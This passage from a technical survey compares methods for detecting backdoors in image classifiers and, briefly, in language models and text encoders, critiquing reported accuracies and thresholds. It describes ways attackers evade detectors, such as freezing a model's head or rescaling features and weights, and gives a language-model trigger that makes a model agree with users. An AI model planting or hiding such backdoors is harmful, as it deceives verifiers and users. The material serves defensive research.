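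The threshold also comes from the reference model. Mirzaei and colleagues compute the rise $S_i$ for individual pictures on this model, transform each to $-\log(1-S_i)$, and fit a normal distribution to the results. They set the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so that the largest of 50 draws from this distribution would stay below it with 95% probability.

For Tiny ImageNet probes, the published thresholds are 1.15 for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 0.92 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so these thresholds are presumably on the logarithmic scale, although the published algorithm compares the plain average with the threshold. If so, the method flags a ResNet-18 when its average rise exceeds about 0.68 and a ViT-B/16 when it exceeds about 0.60.

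The 95% describes the variation between pictures on one clean model, so it doesn't mean that 95% of clean models will pass. To estimate how many would pass, the verifier would need to know how much the average score varies between clean models, which they can't measure with only one reference model.

TRODO-Zero works without the provider's data, but it still requires the weights, a public image collection, and a clean reference model for each architecture. Mirzaei and colleagues list the reference model as a limitation because the verifier has to train one and retune the settings for every new architecture. Their published settings depend on the probe dataset and the architecture but not on the task, so models with 10 and 100 classes get the same threshold.

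Anyone reimplementing the test should also check the units of $\epsilon$, which is about 0.048 for ResNet-18. The paper defines it as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If colours run from 0 to 1, this would allow an average change of less than a quarter of a colour step (1/255) on a 32 × 32 picture. The paper's appendix, however, describes PGD in general with a limit on each pixel, and an $\epsilon$ of that kind would allow each pixel to change by about 12 steps.

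### The two theorems

Mirzaei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, with two theorems about adversarial risk. This is the largest increase in a model's output that a change to the input of length at most $\alpha$ can cause, averaged over the inputs. The proofs assume $\alpha$ is very small, so the risk is roughly $\alpha$ times the average length of the gradient.

The first theorem takes a fixed model $h$ and moves the input distribution away from the training distribution $P$ by adding $s$ to all its moments of one order (for order one, these are the means). The risk on the shifted distribution is then at least

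$$\alpha\,|s|\,C - \alpha\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\nabla_x h(x)\big\|$$

where $C$ depends on the model's higher derivatives. This lower bound grows in proportion to the shift. For a small shift it can be negative, in which case it tells us nothing. It also applies equally to clean models, so it gives no reason to expect a difference between clean and backdoored ones. And since the bound keeps growing with distance, it doesn't explain why TRODO tends to work better with near-OOD pictures than with far-OOD ones, as Mirzaei and colleagues report. The proof also uses a Taylor series, which is a problem for ResNet-18, because its ReLU units have kinks.

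The second theorem covers backdoors. The attacker adds the same trigger vector $t$ to $m$ inputs and gives them all the same label. The model is a least-squares fit to these and $n$ clean examples without label noise. When the clean dataset is large, the adversarial risk grows at least in proportion to $\frac{m}{n}\|t\|$, so more poisoning or a larger trigger makes the model more sensitive.

The proof covers linear models and two-layer networks in a linear approximation around their starting weights. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so it can't have a blind spot in one region and behave normally elsewhere. For such a model, the theorem shows only that poisoning makes the weights larger. It also measures risk on the training distribution, while TRODO uses unrelated images. The proof assumes that the trigger is a fixed vector, so it doesn't cover WaNet triggers, which warp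 the image.

The experiments don't follow the formula closely either. When the share of poisoned training data rose from 1% to 10%, the lower bound rose about tenfold, but TRODO-Zero's accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 79.4%. This helps a verifier, since light poisoning doesn't seem to hide a backdoor. It also suggests that the evidence for TRODO has to come from tests on real networks, because the theorems explain little of what happens there.

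### Results on the original test set

For each of five datasets and two label mappings, Mirzaei and colleagues assembled 320 ResNet-18 models. Half were clean, and the other half contained 20 models for each of eight attacks. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig (faces of public figures). They also prepared versions with adversarial training, which shows the network perturbed inputs during training to make it more robust. The table gives the average accuracy over the five datasets:

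| Models under test | TRODO-Zero | TRODO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 79.4% | 90.7% | 79.3% (MM-BD) |
| All-to-one, adversarial training | 77.0% | 87.3% | 72.3% (FreeEagle) |
| All-to-all | 79.2% | 87.5% | 76.1% (UMD) |
| All-to-all, adversarial training | 78.8% | 86.1% | 57.7% (UMD) |

Flagging every model would have been 50% accurate. TRODO misclassifies about 66 in 320 ordinary all-to-one models without the clean samples, compared with 30 with them.

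The 11.4-point lead the paper claims over earlier methods comes from comparing TRODO, which had clean samples, with MM-BD, which works without any. MM-BD searches from random starting points for inputs that one class wins by an unusually large margin. It is about as accurate as TRODO-Zero on all-to-one models, but TRODO-Zero is more accurate in the other three rows. On ordinary all-to-all models, MM-BD reached only 48.7%, and FreeEagle, which optimises a network's internal representations instead of pictures, reached 58.9%. UMD did better, but it needs a small clean dataset.

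Some of the baseline results are hard to believe. On the all-to-all models, Neural Cleanse has an accuracy of 23.1%, and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to look for a backdoor, has 30.4%. Mirzaei and colleagues write that they set both methods for a false alarm rate of 5%. Half the models are clean, so a method that passes 95% of the clean ones has an accuracy of at least 47.5%, even if it misses every backdoor. Neural Cleanse must have flagged more than half of the clean models to score 23.1%. Either the setting failed badly or these figures measure something else, so they are weak evidence that TRODO is better.

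For TRODO itself, the paper doesn't report separate detection and false alarm rates. On a balanced test set, an accuracy of 79.4% means the detection rate is about 59 percentage points above the false alarm rate. A buyer can't tell from this whether TRODO-Zero detects, for example, 64% of backdoored models with 5% false alarms or 95% with 36% false alarms.

Results by attack are available for the version with clean samples. It handled some sample-specific triggers well, with accuracy between 82.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.2% on GTSRB for the Input-aware attack, which generates a new trigger for each picture. For SSBA, another sample-specific attack, accuracy ranged from 68.1% on MNIST to 90.4% on PubFig. Blended is a simple attack, but accuracy for it was still only 75.8% on GTSRB, compared with 100% on MNIST.

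The number of probe pictures made little difference to TRODO-Zero. With roughly 100 pictures, a tenth of the usual number, its accuracy on all-to-one models was still 77.3%. This makes sense because each picture gets its own ten steps, and additional pictures only make the average more precise. Architecture mattered more, with accuracy of 73.7% on vision transformers. The choice of picture collection also mattered, and Mirzaei and colleagues relate this effect to the collection's FID from the training data.

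### TrojAI and later tests

TrojAI is a series of backdoor-detection competitions run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Nearly half of the models have backdoors, and each model comes with a few clean samples. Some of the triggers work only on certain classes or in certain parts of the picture. Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on six rounds:

| Round | TRODO | K-Arm | MM-BD |
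|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.2% | 91.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| 11 | 61.3% | not reported | 51.3% |

K-Arm, a trigger inversion method that concentrates on the most promising classes, was about as accurate as TRODO and better in three rounds. TRODO was much faster, taking about two minutes per model in round 4, compared with 26 minutes for K-Arm. In round 11, TRODO was not much more accurate than guessing. The TrojAI results are also reported under the name TRODO, which refers to the version that uses clean samples, and the paper gives none for TRODO-Zero.

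A later paper, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), introduces a competing method and reports noticeably worse results for TRODO. It shares its first author with the TRODO paper, so it is not an independent check. On models from BackdoorBench, a public collection, TRODO's accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 89.1% depending on the attack and dataset. The 33 reported values average 78.6%, even though the baselines could use 1% of the clean data. MM-BD averaged 75.6% on the same models, so TRODO's lead over it shrank from 11.4 points to 3.

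TRODO's accuracy can vary widely between test sets. Against the Input-aware attack on GTSRB, it was 99.2% in the first paper and 64.5% in the second. The second test set includes more architectures and different clean models, which may explain much of the gap, but a verifier can't choose which test set its own model will resemble. TRODO also scored 52.0% on object detectors, close to chance. Both papers report the same TRODO accuracies for the six TrojAI rounds, so the second paper's figures are probably not new measurements. The second paper does add a result of 61.7% for K-Arm in round 11.

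*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), an independent study of more than 30,000 models, found that existing detectors that need no clean data fail on most pre-trained models, despite strong results in earlier evaluations. This finding is about data-free detectors in general and is not a score for TRODO-Zero, but it is a reason not to assume that TRODO-Zero's 79.4% on classifiers for five small datasets carries over to large pre-trained networks.

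### Clean models that look suspicious

A high TRODO score shows that small changes easily make a model confident. The reason may be a backdoor, but the model may also just lack robustness. The TRODO paper gives evidence of how common this is in a table reproduced from earlier work on classifiers without backdoors. In that table, the MSP of a vision transformer separated CIFAR-10 pictures from OOD pictures with an AUROC of 0.975. After small perturbations to both sets, the AUROC was 0.002, so nearly every OOD picture had a higher MSP than nearly every CIFAR-10 picture. With two kinds of adversarial training, the AUROC under attack was 0.174 and 0.325.

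Confidence on unrelated pictures is easy to manipulate in clean models too, and the training method affects how easy it is. TRODO works only if backdoored models are more sensitive than clean ones at the chosen perturbation size. A clean model that is much less robust than the reference model could exceed the threshold, and a robust backdoored model could stay below it. Mirzaei and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, and accuracy fell by only a few points. But they used mild perturbations of at most 2 colour steps per pixel, and a provider's training recipe could differ from the verifier's in many other ways.

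*DISTIL* describes the same problem for trigger inversion, and adds that if the attacker used adversarial training, the recovered pattern may even fool a clean model more than the backdoored one. TRODO also changes pixels directly and cannot distinguish a planted weakness from an ordinary one.

Natural backdoors are a related source of false alarms. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the dataset, so a provider can create them without doing anything wrong. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that scanners can produce hundreds of false alarms over thousands of models, and proposes removing them by checking whether a recovered trigger consists of the same features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. This check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms of ABS but caused up to 30% more misses. A TRODO user can't apply it because there is no recovered trigger or pair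 of classes to examine.

According to *DECK* (2022), TrojAI's organisers adversarially trained the clean models in round 4 to reduce false alarms, but the best entrant still raised 14. This change should have helped TRODO, whose accuracy rose from 77.2% in round 3 to 82.8% in round 4, though the rounds differed in other ways. A buyer can't count on this help, because an honest provider may never have used adversarial training.

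Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, could also distort the score. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes the MSP but not which class the model predicts. In the invented example above, the first model had a rise of 0.27 and the second 0.71. If we double the first model's logits and halve the second's, the same pictures give rises of 0.45 and 0.42. This reverses the models' order, although neither model's predictions change.

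An attacker could exploit this by scaling down the last layer of a backdoored model, without reducing the model's accuracy. Mirzaei and colleagues don't test this, but they test two attackers who train their models to evade TRODO. The first tries to make confidence similar on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the second tries to shrink the rise in confidence. With clean samples available, TRODO's accuracy on all-to-one models fell from 90.7% to 85.3% against the first attacker and 87.1% against the second. On all-to-all models, the second attacker reduced it from 87.5% to 75.9%.

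A verifier would need reference models even without the probe pictures. The detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) examines only the final layer's weights, but it needs known clean and backdoored models to set its threshold for each architecture and dataset. For TRODO-Zero, a verifier could train perhaps twenty clean models on public data, with different training recipes and numbers of classes, and run the test on all of them. If their scores fell on both sides of the threshold, a high score for the provider's model would be very weak evidence of a backdoor.

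## Synthetic inputs made without any dataset

TRODO-Zero needs no data from the provider, but it starts from a public collection of photographs. A verifier can instead make inputs from random numbers and the model's responses. Papers on backdoor detection call such tests data-free.

These methods differ mainly in where the synthetic input enters the network. An image classifier turns pixels into features over many layers, and its last part, the prediction head, turns the final features into one logit per class. The verifier can feed in a synthetic image at the front, synthetic features at a middle layer, or a vector at the head. Tests that start later in the network need less computation but cover less of it.

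### Synthetic images

DeepInspect (2019) first uses model inversion to build a replacement for the missing training set. For each class, it starts from an arbitrary image and changes the pixels until the model confidently assigns the image to that class. The resulting images need not be recognizable to a person.

DeepInspect then trains a conditional generator, a network that takes random noise and a class and produces a candidate trigger for that class. The generator learns to make small triggers that cause the model to assign the substitute images to that class. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small trigger for one class suggests a backdoor. The DeepInspect paper presents the method as black-box, although training such a generator usually uses gradients taken through the model.

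These sizes are harder to interpret than those in Neural Cleanse, which starts from real images. The model may assign a substitute image to its class only because of a few details that this particular model responds to. A small change could then move the image into almost any other class, so the backdoor's target class would stand out less.

DF-TND, from 2020, skips the substitutes and starts from images of random noise. For each one, it searches for a limited change that excites the neurons of a late layer as strongly as possible, without aiming at any class. It assumes that some neurons in a backdoored network respond strongly to the trigger, and that exciting them raises the logit of the target class more than the others. If $x_i$ is a noise image, $x_i'$ the same image after the search, and $z_k$ the logit of class $k$, the signal is the average rise

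$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_k(x_i') - z_k(x_i)\big]$$

The method flags the model if the largest $R_k$ exceeds a threshold, and identifies the corresponding class as the target. It needs the weights because the search uses gradients.

DF-TND did badly in a later comparison. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had a detection rate of 7.33% and a false alarm rate of 9.05% on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean image classifiers. The detection rate is strict because it counts only models for which the method also named the right target class. But for the two datasets with the most classes, Yu and colleagues made the task easier by searching only the class that looked most like the target.

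### Features at a middle layer

FreeEagle (2023) cuts the network at a middle layer and works only with the second half. For each class, it starts from an arbitrary set of features at the cut and optimises them until the second half assigns them to that class. The result is a synthetic intermediate representation that need not correspond to any image.

The signal is in the probabilities that the representation gives to the other classes. Let $h_s$ be the representation optimised for class $s$ in a model with $K$ classes, and $p_t(h_s)$ the probability that the second half assigns to class $t$. Averaging over all the other classes gives

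$$v_t = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s \neq t} p_t(h_s)$$

Suppose that in a clean ten-class model, each representation gets a probability of 0.91 for its own class and the remaining 0.09 is spread evenly, so every $v_t$ is 0.01. In a backdoored model, the target class might get 0.05 of that remainder from almost every representation, leaving about 0.005 for each of the others and making the target an outlier. The reasoning is that training has made the trigger's features override those of any class in the second half of the model, so the target's region lies close to all the others.

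The verifier uses an outlier test across the classes to decide whether the model has a backdoor. FreeEagle is also designed to detect source-specific backdoors, for which a single pair of classes should stand out instead of a whole class. The verifier needs the weights of the model's second half and has to run one optimisation per class.

BARBIE (2025) also inverts representations for each class, but it makes two sets. The first should resemble the features of normal inputs, and the second should exaggerate whatever is abnormal about the class. BARBIE then computes a relative competition score, which measures how strongly one representation dominates another in determining the output. For example, if the model nearly always assigns an equal mix of two classes' features to the same class, that class dominates.

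The score is meant to measure latent separability, the tendency of triggered images to cluster separately from genuine members of the target class in feature space. BARBIE compares several indicators based on the score with their values for clean reference models, so it needs those models as well as the weights of the model being checked. It reports whether the model has a backdoor but does not identify the target class.

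### Random vectors at the prediction head

Yu and colleagues propose HTell, which feeds random vectors directly into the head without any optimisation. They argue that planting a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. If so, random vectors should land in or near that region more often than in the regions of other classes.

The verifier first runs 32 images of random noise through the network and records the range of the features that reach the head. Many architectures end in a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. For these, HTell usually draws every component of its vectors uniformly between 0 and 1. If the features include both positive and negative values, it draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest absolute value observed.

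The head turns each vector into probabilities. With $p_{n,i}$ for the probability of class $i$ on vector $n$, the usual signal is the average

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

HTell flags the model if the largest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, and names the corresponding class as the target. For one architecture, PreactResNet-18, it uses the square root of the sum of squared probabilities instead of their average. This gives more weight to a class that a few vectors activate strongly. For example, if four vectors give one class probabilities of 0.25 each and another class 1, 0, 0 and 0, both classes average 0.25, but the second measure is 0.5 for the first class and 1 for the second.

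The verifier must know the architecture and be able to run the head separately, but the method doesn't use gradients. The distribution of the random vectors strongly affects the results. On ResNet-18 models, uniform vectors gave a detection rate of 99.1% and a false alarm rate of 1.1%, compared with 81.3% and 8.2% for normally distributed ones. On EfficientNet, normally distributed vectors did better, with 96.8% and 0%, compared with 62.5% and 10.0% for uniform ones. So even random vectors have to resemble the head's normal input, at least in their range.

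A short calculation shows what HTell measures when the head is a single linear layer. The logit of class $i$ is then $z_i = w_i^\top h + b_i$, where $w_i$ holds one weight per feature and $b_i$ is the bias, a constant. Each component of a uniform vector averages one half, so over $D$ features the average logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_i] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_{i,d} + b_i$$

Suppose a ten-class head has 512 features and equal biases, and its weights average 0 for nine classes and 0.01 for the tenth. On the uniform vectors, the tenth class then has an average logit of 2.56, compared with 0 for the others. Ignoring the variation between vectors, its probability is about 0.59, while a balanced head would give every class 0.10. The shift is too small to notice in any single weight, but it becomes obvious in the logit, which sums its effect over all 512 weights.

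With normally distributed vectors, a class's average logit is its bias, and the overall size of its weights determines how much the logit varies. A class with large weights gets very high logits on some vectors and very low ones on others, and the softmax turns the high ones into large probabilities.

### Reading the weights alone

The calculation also shows that a linear head's response to random vectors depends only on its weights and biases, so the verifier could inspect those directly. DFBScanner, the detector from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, does this and needs no input. Yinbo Yu is first author on both papers, which share much of their reasoning.

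The DFBScanner paper explains why a backdoor should leave a mark in the last layer. Let $f(\hat{x})$ be the features of a triggered training image and $p_t$ the probability that the model gives the target class. For the standard classification loss $L$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\, f(\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t} = p_t - 1$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so each triggered image shifts the target class's weights in the direction of the image's features and raises the class's bias, unless the model is already certain of the target class. If the features are never negative, none of these steps lowers any of those weights, so their average should rise.

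An earlier detector, DQ, uses only this average. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, it detected 57.78% of backdoored models with 15.51% false alarms, so the average alone is not reliable. In the DFBScanner paper, for example, the target in a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor had the largest bias but no unusual average weight. In two PreactResNet-18 models, the target's weights had a long tail of low values instead.

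DFBScanner combines several indicators into one anomaly score for each class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the list of scores with that of clean models. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. On more than 5,000 backdoored models, the paper reports a detection rate of 97.17% and a false alarm rate of 0.95%, with each scan taking about one millisecond on an ordinary processor.

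### HTell's results

Yu and colleagues trained more than 6,000 backdoored and more than 700 clean models, covering 14 architectures and 21 attacks. Their headline rates come from the main part of this collection, 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models that they had not used for calibration. HTell detected 99.03% of these backdoored models, missing 47, and falsely flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, or 9 models. Because it was measured on 426 clean models, HTell's false alarm rate is estimated much more precisely than CLIP-Inspector's. The 95% confidence interval for HTell's rate is about 1% to 4%, assuming that new clean models resemble those tested.

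They ran the slower methods on the smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models:

| Method | Input enters at | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | Image | 7.33% | 9.05% | 2.5 hours |
| MM-BD | Image | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | Middle layer | 35.04% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| BARBIE | Later layers | 87.85% | 59.05% | 1.7 hours |
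| HTell | Head | 98.96% | 1.72% | 12 milliseconds |
| DQ | None (weights only) | 57.78% | 15.51% | 0.2 milliseconds |

BARBIE doesn't identify a backdoor's target, so its detection rate counts any flag on a backdoored model. It also wrongly flagged more than half of the clean models.

HTell's designers ran the comparison that produced the large gaps in this table, and they retuned the other methods' thresholds on a larger set of models than HTell's own. The results for MM-BD give some reason for caution. Its accuracy on all-to-one backdoors averaged 79.3% in the TRODO paper, but the rates above would make it right for only about 58% of a set split evenly between clean and backdoored models. The requirement to name the right target may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain why MM-BD wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of the clean models.

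HTell also detected several attacks outside the main test. Two of these, Adaptive-patch and LOTUS, are designed to keep triggered images from forming a separate cluster or to spread several triggers over different groups of images. HTell identified 87 of 88 models backdoored with these two attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean models.

All-to-all and clean-label attacks needed a different rule. A clean-label attack adds triggers to training images but leaves their labels correct. In both cases, there may be no single class with an unusual response, so Yu and colleagues compare the whole list of $r_i$ with the average list from known clean models. This variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all models and raised 8 false alarms on 210 clean ones. For clean-label attacks, it detected 86 of 88 models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30. (The published rule flags a model when the cosine of the two lists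 is above a threshold, which makes sense only if "cosine" means a distance here.)

### Backdoor or unequal classes?

Imbalanced training data, as well as a backdoor, could produce a dominant class. Every training image pulls the weights of its labelled class towards its features, whether or not it carries a trigger. A class with many more images than the others could therefore end up with larger weights or a higher bias, even in a clean model.

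Poisoning also changes the size of the classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. Yu and colleagues normally use a poisoning rate of 10%. If an attacker moves that share of all the images into one class, that class ends up with roughly twice as many images as any other. HTell might then be detecting the imbalance rather than the backdoor. If so, it would wrongly flag a provider that had twice as many photographs of one type of sign as of any other.

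Two results suggest that imbalance is not the whole explanation. When Yu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, the target class had only about a tenth more images than the other classes, and HTell still detected 43 of 48 models. It also found all 64 backdoors planted with DFBA, an attack that edits the weights of a finished model and uses no training images. However, clean-label attacks, which leave the class sizes unchanged, are among those for which the original rule doesn't apply.

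HTell's false alarm rate was only 1.71% on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset whose classes vary widely in size. But the clean models used to set the threshold were trained on the same unequal classes. A more direct test would train clean CIFAR-10 models with one class doubled in size and count how many of them HTell flags.

### The data behind the threshold

HTell is data-free only during the test itself. Beforehand, Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the random distribution, the signal and the threshold for each architecture. They picked the threshold that detected the most backdoors while keeping false alarms below 5%. If the clean models were spread evenly, each architecture had only about seven, so a rate below 5% meant no false alarms.

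The threshold must also depend on the number of classes. A perfectly balanced head gives each class an average probability of 0.10 if there are ten classes and about 0.02 if there are 43. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.179 for a ten-class task and 0.081 for a 43-class task.

All these models were trained on the same four datasets as the models under test. The firm buying a traffic-sign classifier can't train such models without the provider's images. It would have to calibrate on public data, using the same architecture and number of classes, and hope that the threshold also works for the provider's model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are hard to determine for a new architecture, and that detectors of this kind tend to lose accuracy when architectures and datasets vary freely.

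The variant for all-to-all attacks may depend on the data even more. It compares responses class by class, so the clean models should have the same classes as the suspect model, in the same order. Otherwise the responses might differ only because the models do different tasks.

A model-sharing platform has an easier job than a buyer with a single model because it can compare many models with each other. Yu and colleagues used HTell's score to rank collections of clean and backdoored models without setting a threshold. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every backdoored model ranks above every clean one. It was at least 91% on the CIFAR-10 collections and close to 100% on the GTSRB collections.

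### Attackers who leave the head alone

A test at the head can only find a backdoor that affects the head. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its head, and then train the rest of the network on poisoned data. The earlier layers learn to turn triggered images into features that the clean head already assigns to the target class.

Yu and colleagues tried this with 280 models on two datasets. HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, so it found only 22 of them. The attack lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and the backdoors worked slightly better than before. A second attack, which penalises differences between the weights of different classes during training, reduced the detection rate to 53.6% and 38.6% but lowered accuracy more.

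With a frozen head, moving the random vectors back to the input of the last feature block brought the detection rate back up to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB. Yu and colleagues present this as a practical countermeasure, but they report no false alarm rate for it, so it is unclear how many clean models it would flag. An attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

Slower methods that start nearer the input are still worth considering, because a synthetic image passes through every layer and can in principle reveal a backdoor anywhere in the network. The results for DF-TND and MM-BD show that this is difficult in practice.

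### Pre-trained models

HTell's figures contrast with the main finding of *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. It found that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained models. The study also improved these methods, but serious vulnerabilities remained.

They then treated convergence speed, which usually means how quickly an optimisation settles on its result, as a side channel, a source of information that earlier detectors had not used. With it, they traced the cause of the remaining vulnerabilities and built a new data-free detector that did better than the existing methods they compared it with. Convergence speed could help because a search for a class with a planted shortcut might finish in fewer steps, even if the final scores of all the classes look alike. The study still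 lists unresolved problems.

This doesn't directly contradict HTell's 99.03%. The HTell paper appeared in May 2026, three months before the conference, so the study's "existing methods" probably don't include it. The models also differed. A pre-trained model has usually learned from a large general dataset before someone adapts it to a particular task, whereas Yu and colleagues describe their clean models as trained from scratch, and their datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) are small.

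Yu and colleagues came closest to testing pre-training with two attacks on image encoders, BadEncoder and DRUPE. In these attacks, the attacker plants the backdoor in the encoder, and the user trains a new head on top of it. HTell detected 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. This is encouraging because the attacker never touched the head. But all the encoders were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers had set the thresholds on other classifiers built the same way.

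HTell's main result comes from conditions that the USENIX study gives good reason to distrust. Its success on small models trained from scratch is not evidence that it works on a large network that a provider has downloaded and fine-tuned. A verifier could first measure HTell's error rates on public models tuned for the purpose, as with CLIP-Inspector.

### What a synthetic input inherits from the model

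Unlike a photograph, an input made by optimisation depends on the model under test, because every step follows the model's gradients. It therefore reflects the features the model associates with each class, including any trigger the model has learned for that class.

Searching for inputs that raise the target's logit can help reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is the easiest way to raise that logit, the search should move towards it, even without examples of the training data. The same applies to synthetic features, which automatically fit the part of the network that produced them.

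But the search would also pick up anything else that makes a class easy to reach, including the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models. The random starting weights can matter too. Yu and colleagues suspect that BARBIE flagged so many clean models because their benchmark contains clean models trained from different random seeds. In tests with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, BARBIE's false alarm rate was 5% for one architecture and 80% for another. The rate was 10% in the experiment with image encoders, where they gave BARBIE 40 additional clean classifiers as references. BARBIE may therefore work reasonably well if the reference models closely match the suspect one, but this is the hardest condition to meet for a verifier without the training data.

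Outside knowledge of images can make the search less dependent on the suspect model. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images step by step. They start from pure noise and use the suspect classifier's gradients to steer each step towards inputs that favour a target class over a source class. Before computing each new gradient, they add uniform random noise, in amounts that shrink as the process continues, to make the search less likely to settle on an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The verifier needs no images, but the diffusion model was trained on some, so the results may depend on how well that training data suits the suspect model's task.

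HTell's random vectors take much less from the model, only the range of its features, but an attacker can exploit that range too. In a network with a ReLU before a linear head, the attacker can multiply all the features that reach the head by 10 and divide the head's weights by 10. Every image then gets the same logits as before, so the model's accuracy and the backdoor are unaffected.

HTell's uniform vectors still run from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the target's average weight falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its average logit from 2.56 to 0.256, and its probability from 0.59 to about 0.13. That is close to the 0.10 expected from a balanced head, so the model would probably pass. Neither of the two evasion attacks that Yu and colleagues tested works this way.

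The verifier can undo the rescaling by drawing the uniform vectors from the range of features observed on the noise images, instead of fixing the upper limit at 1. Those features would be ten times larger, so the random vectors would grow by the same factor and the original logits would return. Yu and colleagues mention that the upper limit could be estimated this way, but they kept it at 1 because that was enough for the models they had.

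## Language models and text encoders

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be changed slightly, only swapped for another, so gradients don't lead a verifier directly to a trigger. There are also too many possible phrases to try them all. The trigger in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Khilar also cites a competition in which gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly as many as randomly sampled sentences did.

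Single-token triggers are easier to find, because a verifier can try every token. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes such a scan for LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a text-to-image model. The scan ranks trigger tokens highly, along with tokens of similar meaning or spelling. For each attack setting, it raised no false alarms on 120 clean LoRAs trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones.

The trigger need not be a phrase, though. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks in which a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style activates the backdoor. The target may also be a behaviour. In Khilar's example, the trigger makes the model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. Neural Cleanse and CLIP-Inspector compare a suspicious class with innocent ones, but when the target is a behaviour, there are no classes to compare.

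### Out of distribution for a language model

Developers usually pretrain language models on a very broad corpus and seldom release it. A verifier therefore can't show that a sentence is OOD relative to that corpus, and most ordinary sentences probably resemble something in it.

Fine-tuning data is narrower, so if a provider fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, a question about cooking is clearly OOD relative to that data. The comparison with fine-tuning data matters more when the attacker plants the backdoor during fine-tuning, because the trigger may work only in text like the poisoned examples.

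Unlike the buyer of a traffic-sign classifier, the verifier can often download the public model that the provider started from and compare it with the provider's version.

### AMDET

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Neural Cleanse group) presents AMDET, a test for backdoors in text encoders such as CLIP's. An attacker might train the encoder to produce the vector for "cat" whenever the text contains a certain word. Any image generator or search system that uses the encoder then inherits the backdoor.

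An encoder computes a vector for every token in a text, and AMDET measures how similar these vectors are. For a text with $N$ tokens and vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{Sim} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Wang and colleagues compared 375 texts with a trigger and 375 without on three kinds of encoder. The similarity was clearly higher with the trigger, typically around 0.8. They call this feature assimilation and attribute it to attention, the mechanism by which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Most of the attention goes to the trigger if the text contains one, and otherwise to a special token at the start.

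Attention concentrates on one token in both cases, but the paper's proof assumes that the start token contributes a small vector compared with the other tokens, while the trigger contributes one of ordinary size. Under this assumption, the trigger makes the tokens' new vectors more similar than the start token does. Suppose each new vector is the sum of 90% of the shared token's vector and 10% of the token's own original vector, and all the original vectors are perpendicular. If they all have length 1, two new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the shared token's vector has length 0.1 and the others still have length 1, the similarity is only 0.45.

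To look for a backdoor, AMDET inserts an adjustable vector $v$ after the start token and optimises it by gradient descent. The vector doesn't have to correspond to any word, which avoids the problem of discrete tokens. If $\hat P$ is prompt $P$ with $v$ inserted, $\hat x_i$ are its token vectors, $f$ is the suspect encoder and $f_0$ a public encoder assumed to be clean, the search solves

$$\min_v \sum_P \Big[-\sum_{i,j}\cos(\hat x_i, \hat x_j) + \lambda \cos\big(f(P), f(\hat P)\big) + \gamma \cos\big(f(\hat P), f_0(\hat P)\big)\Big]$$

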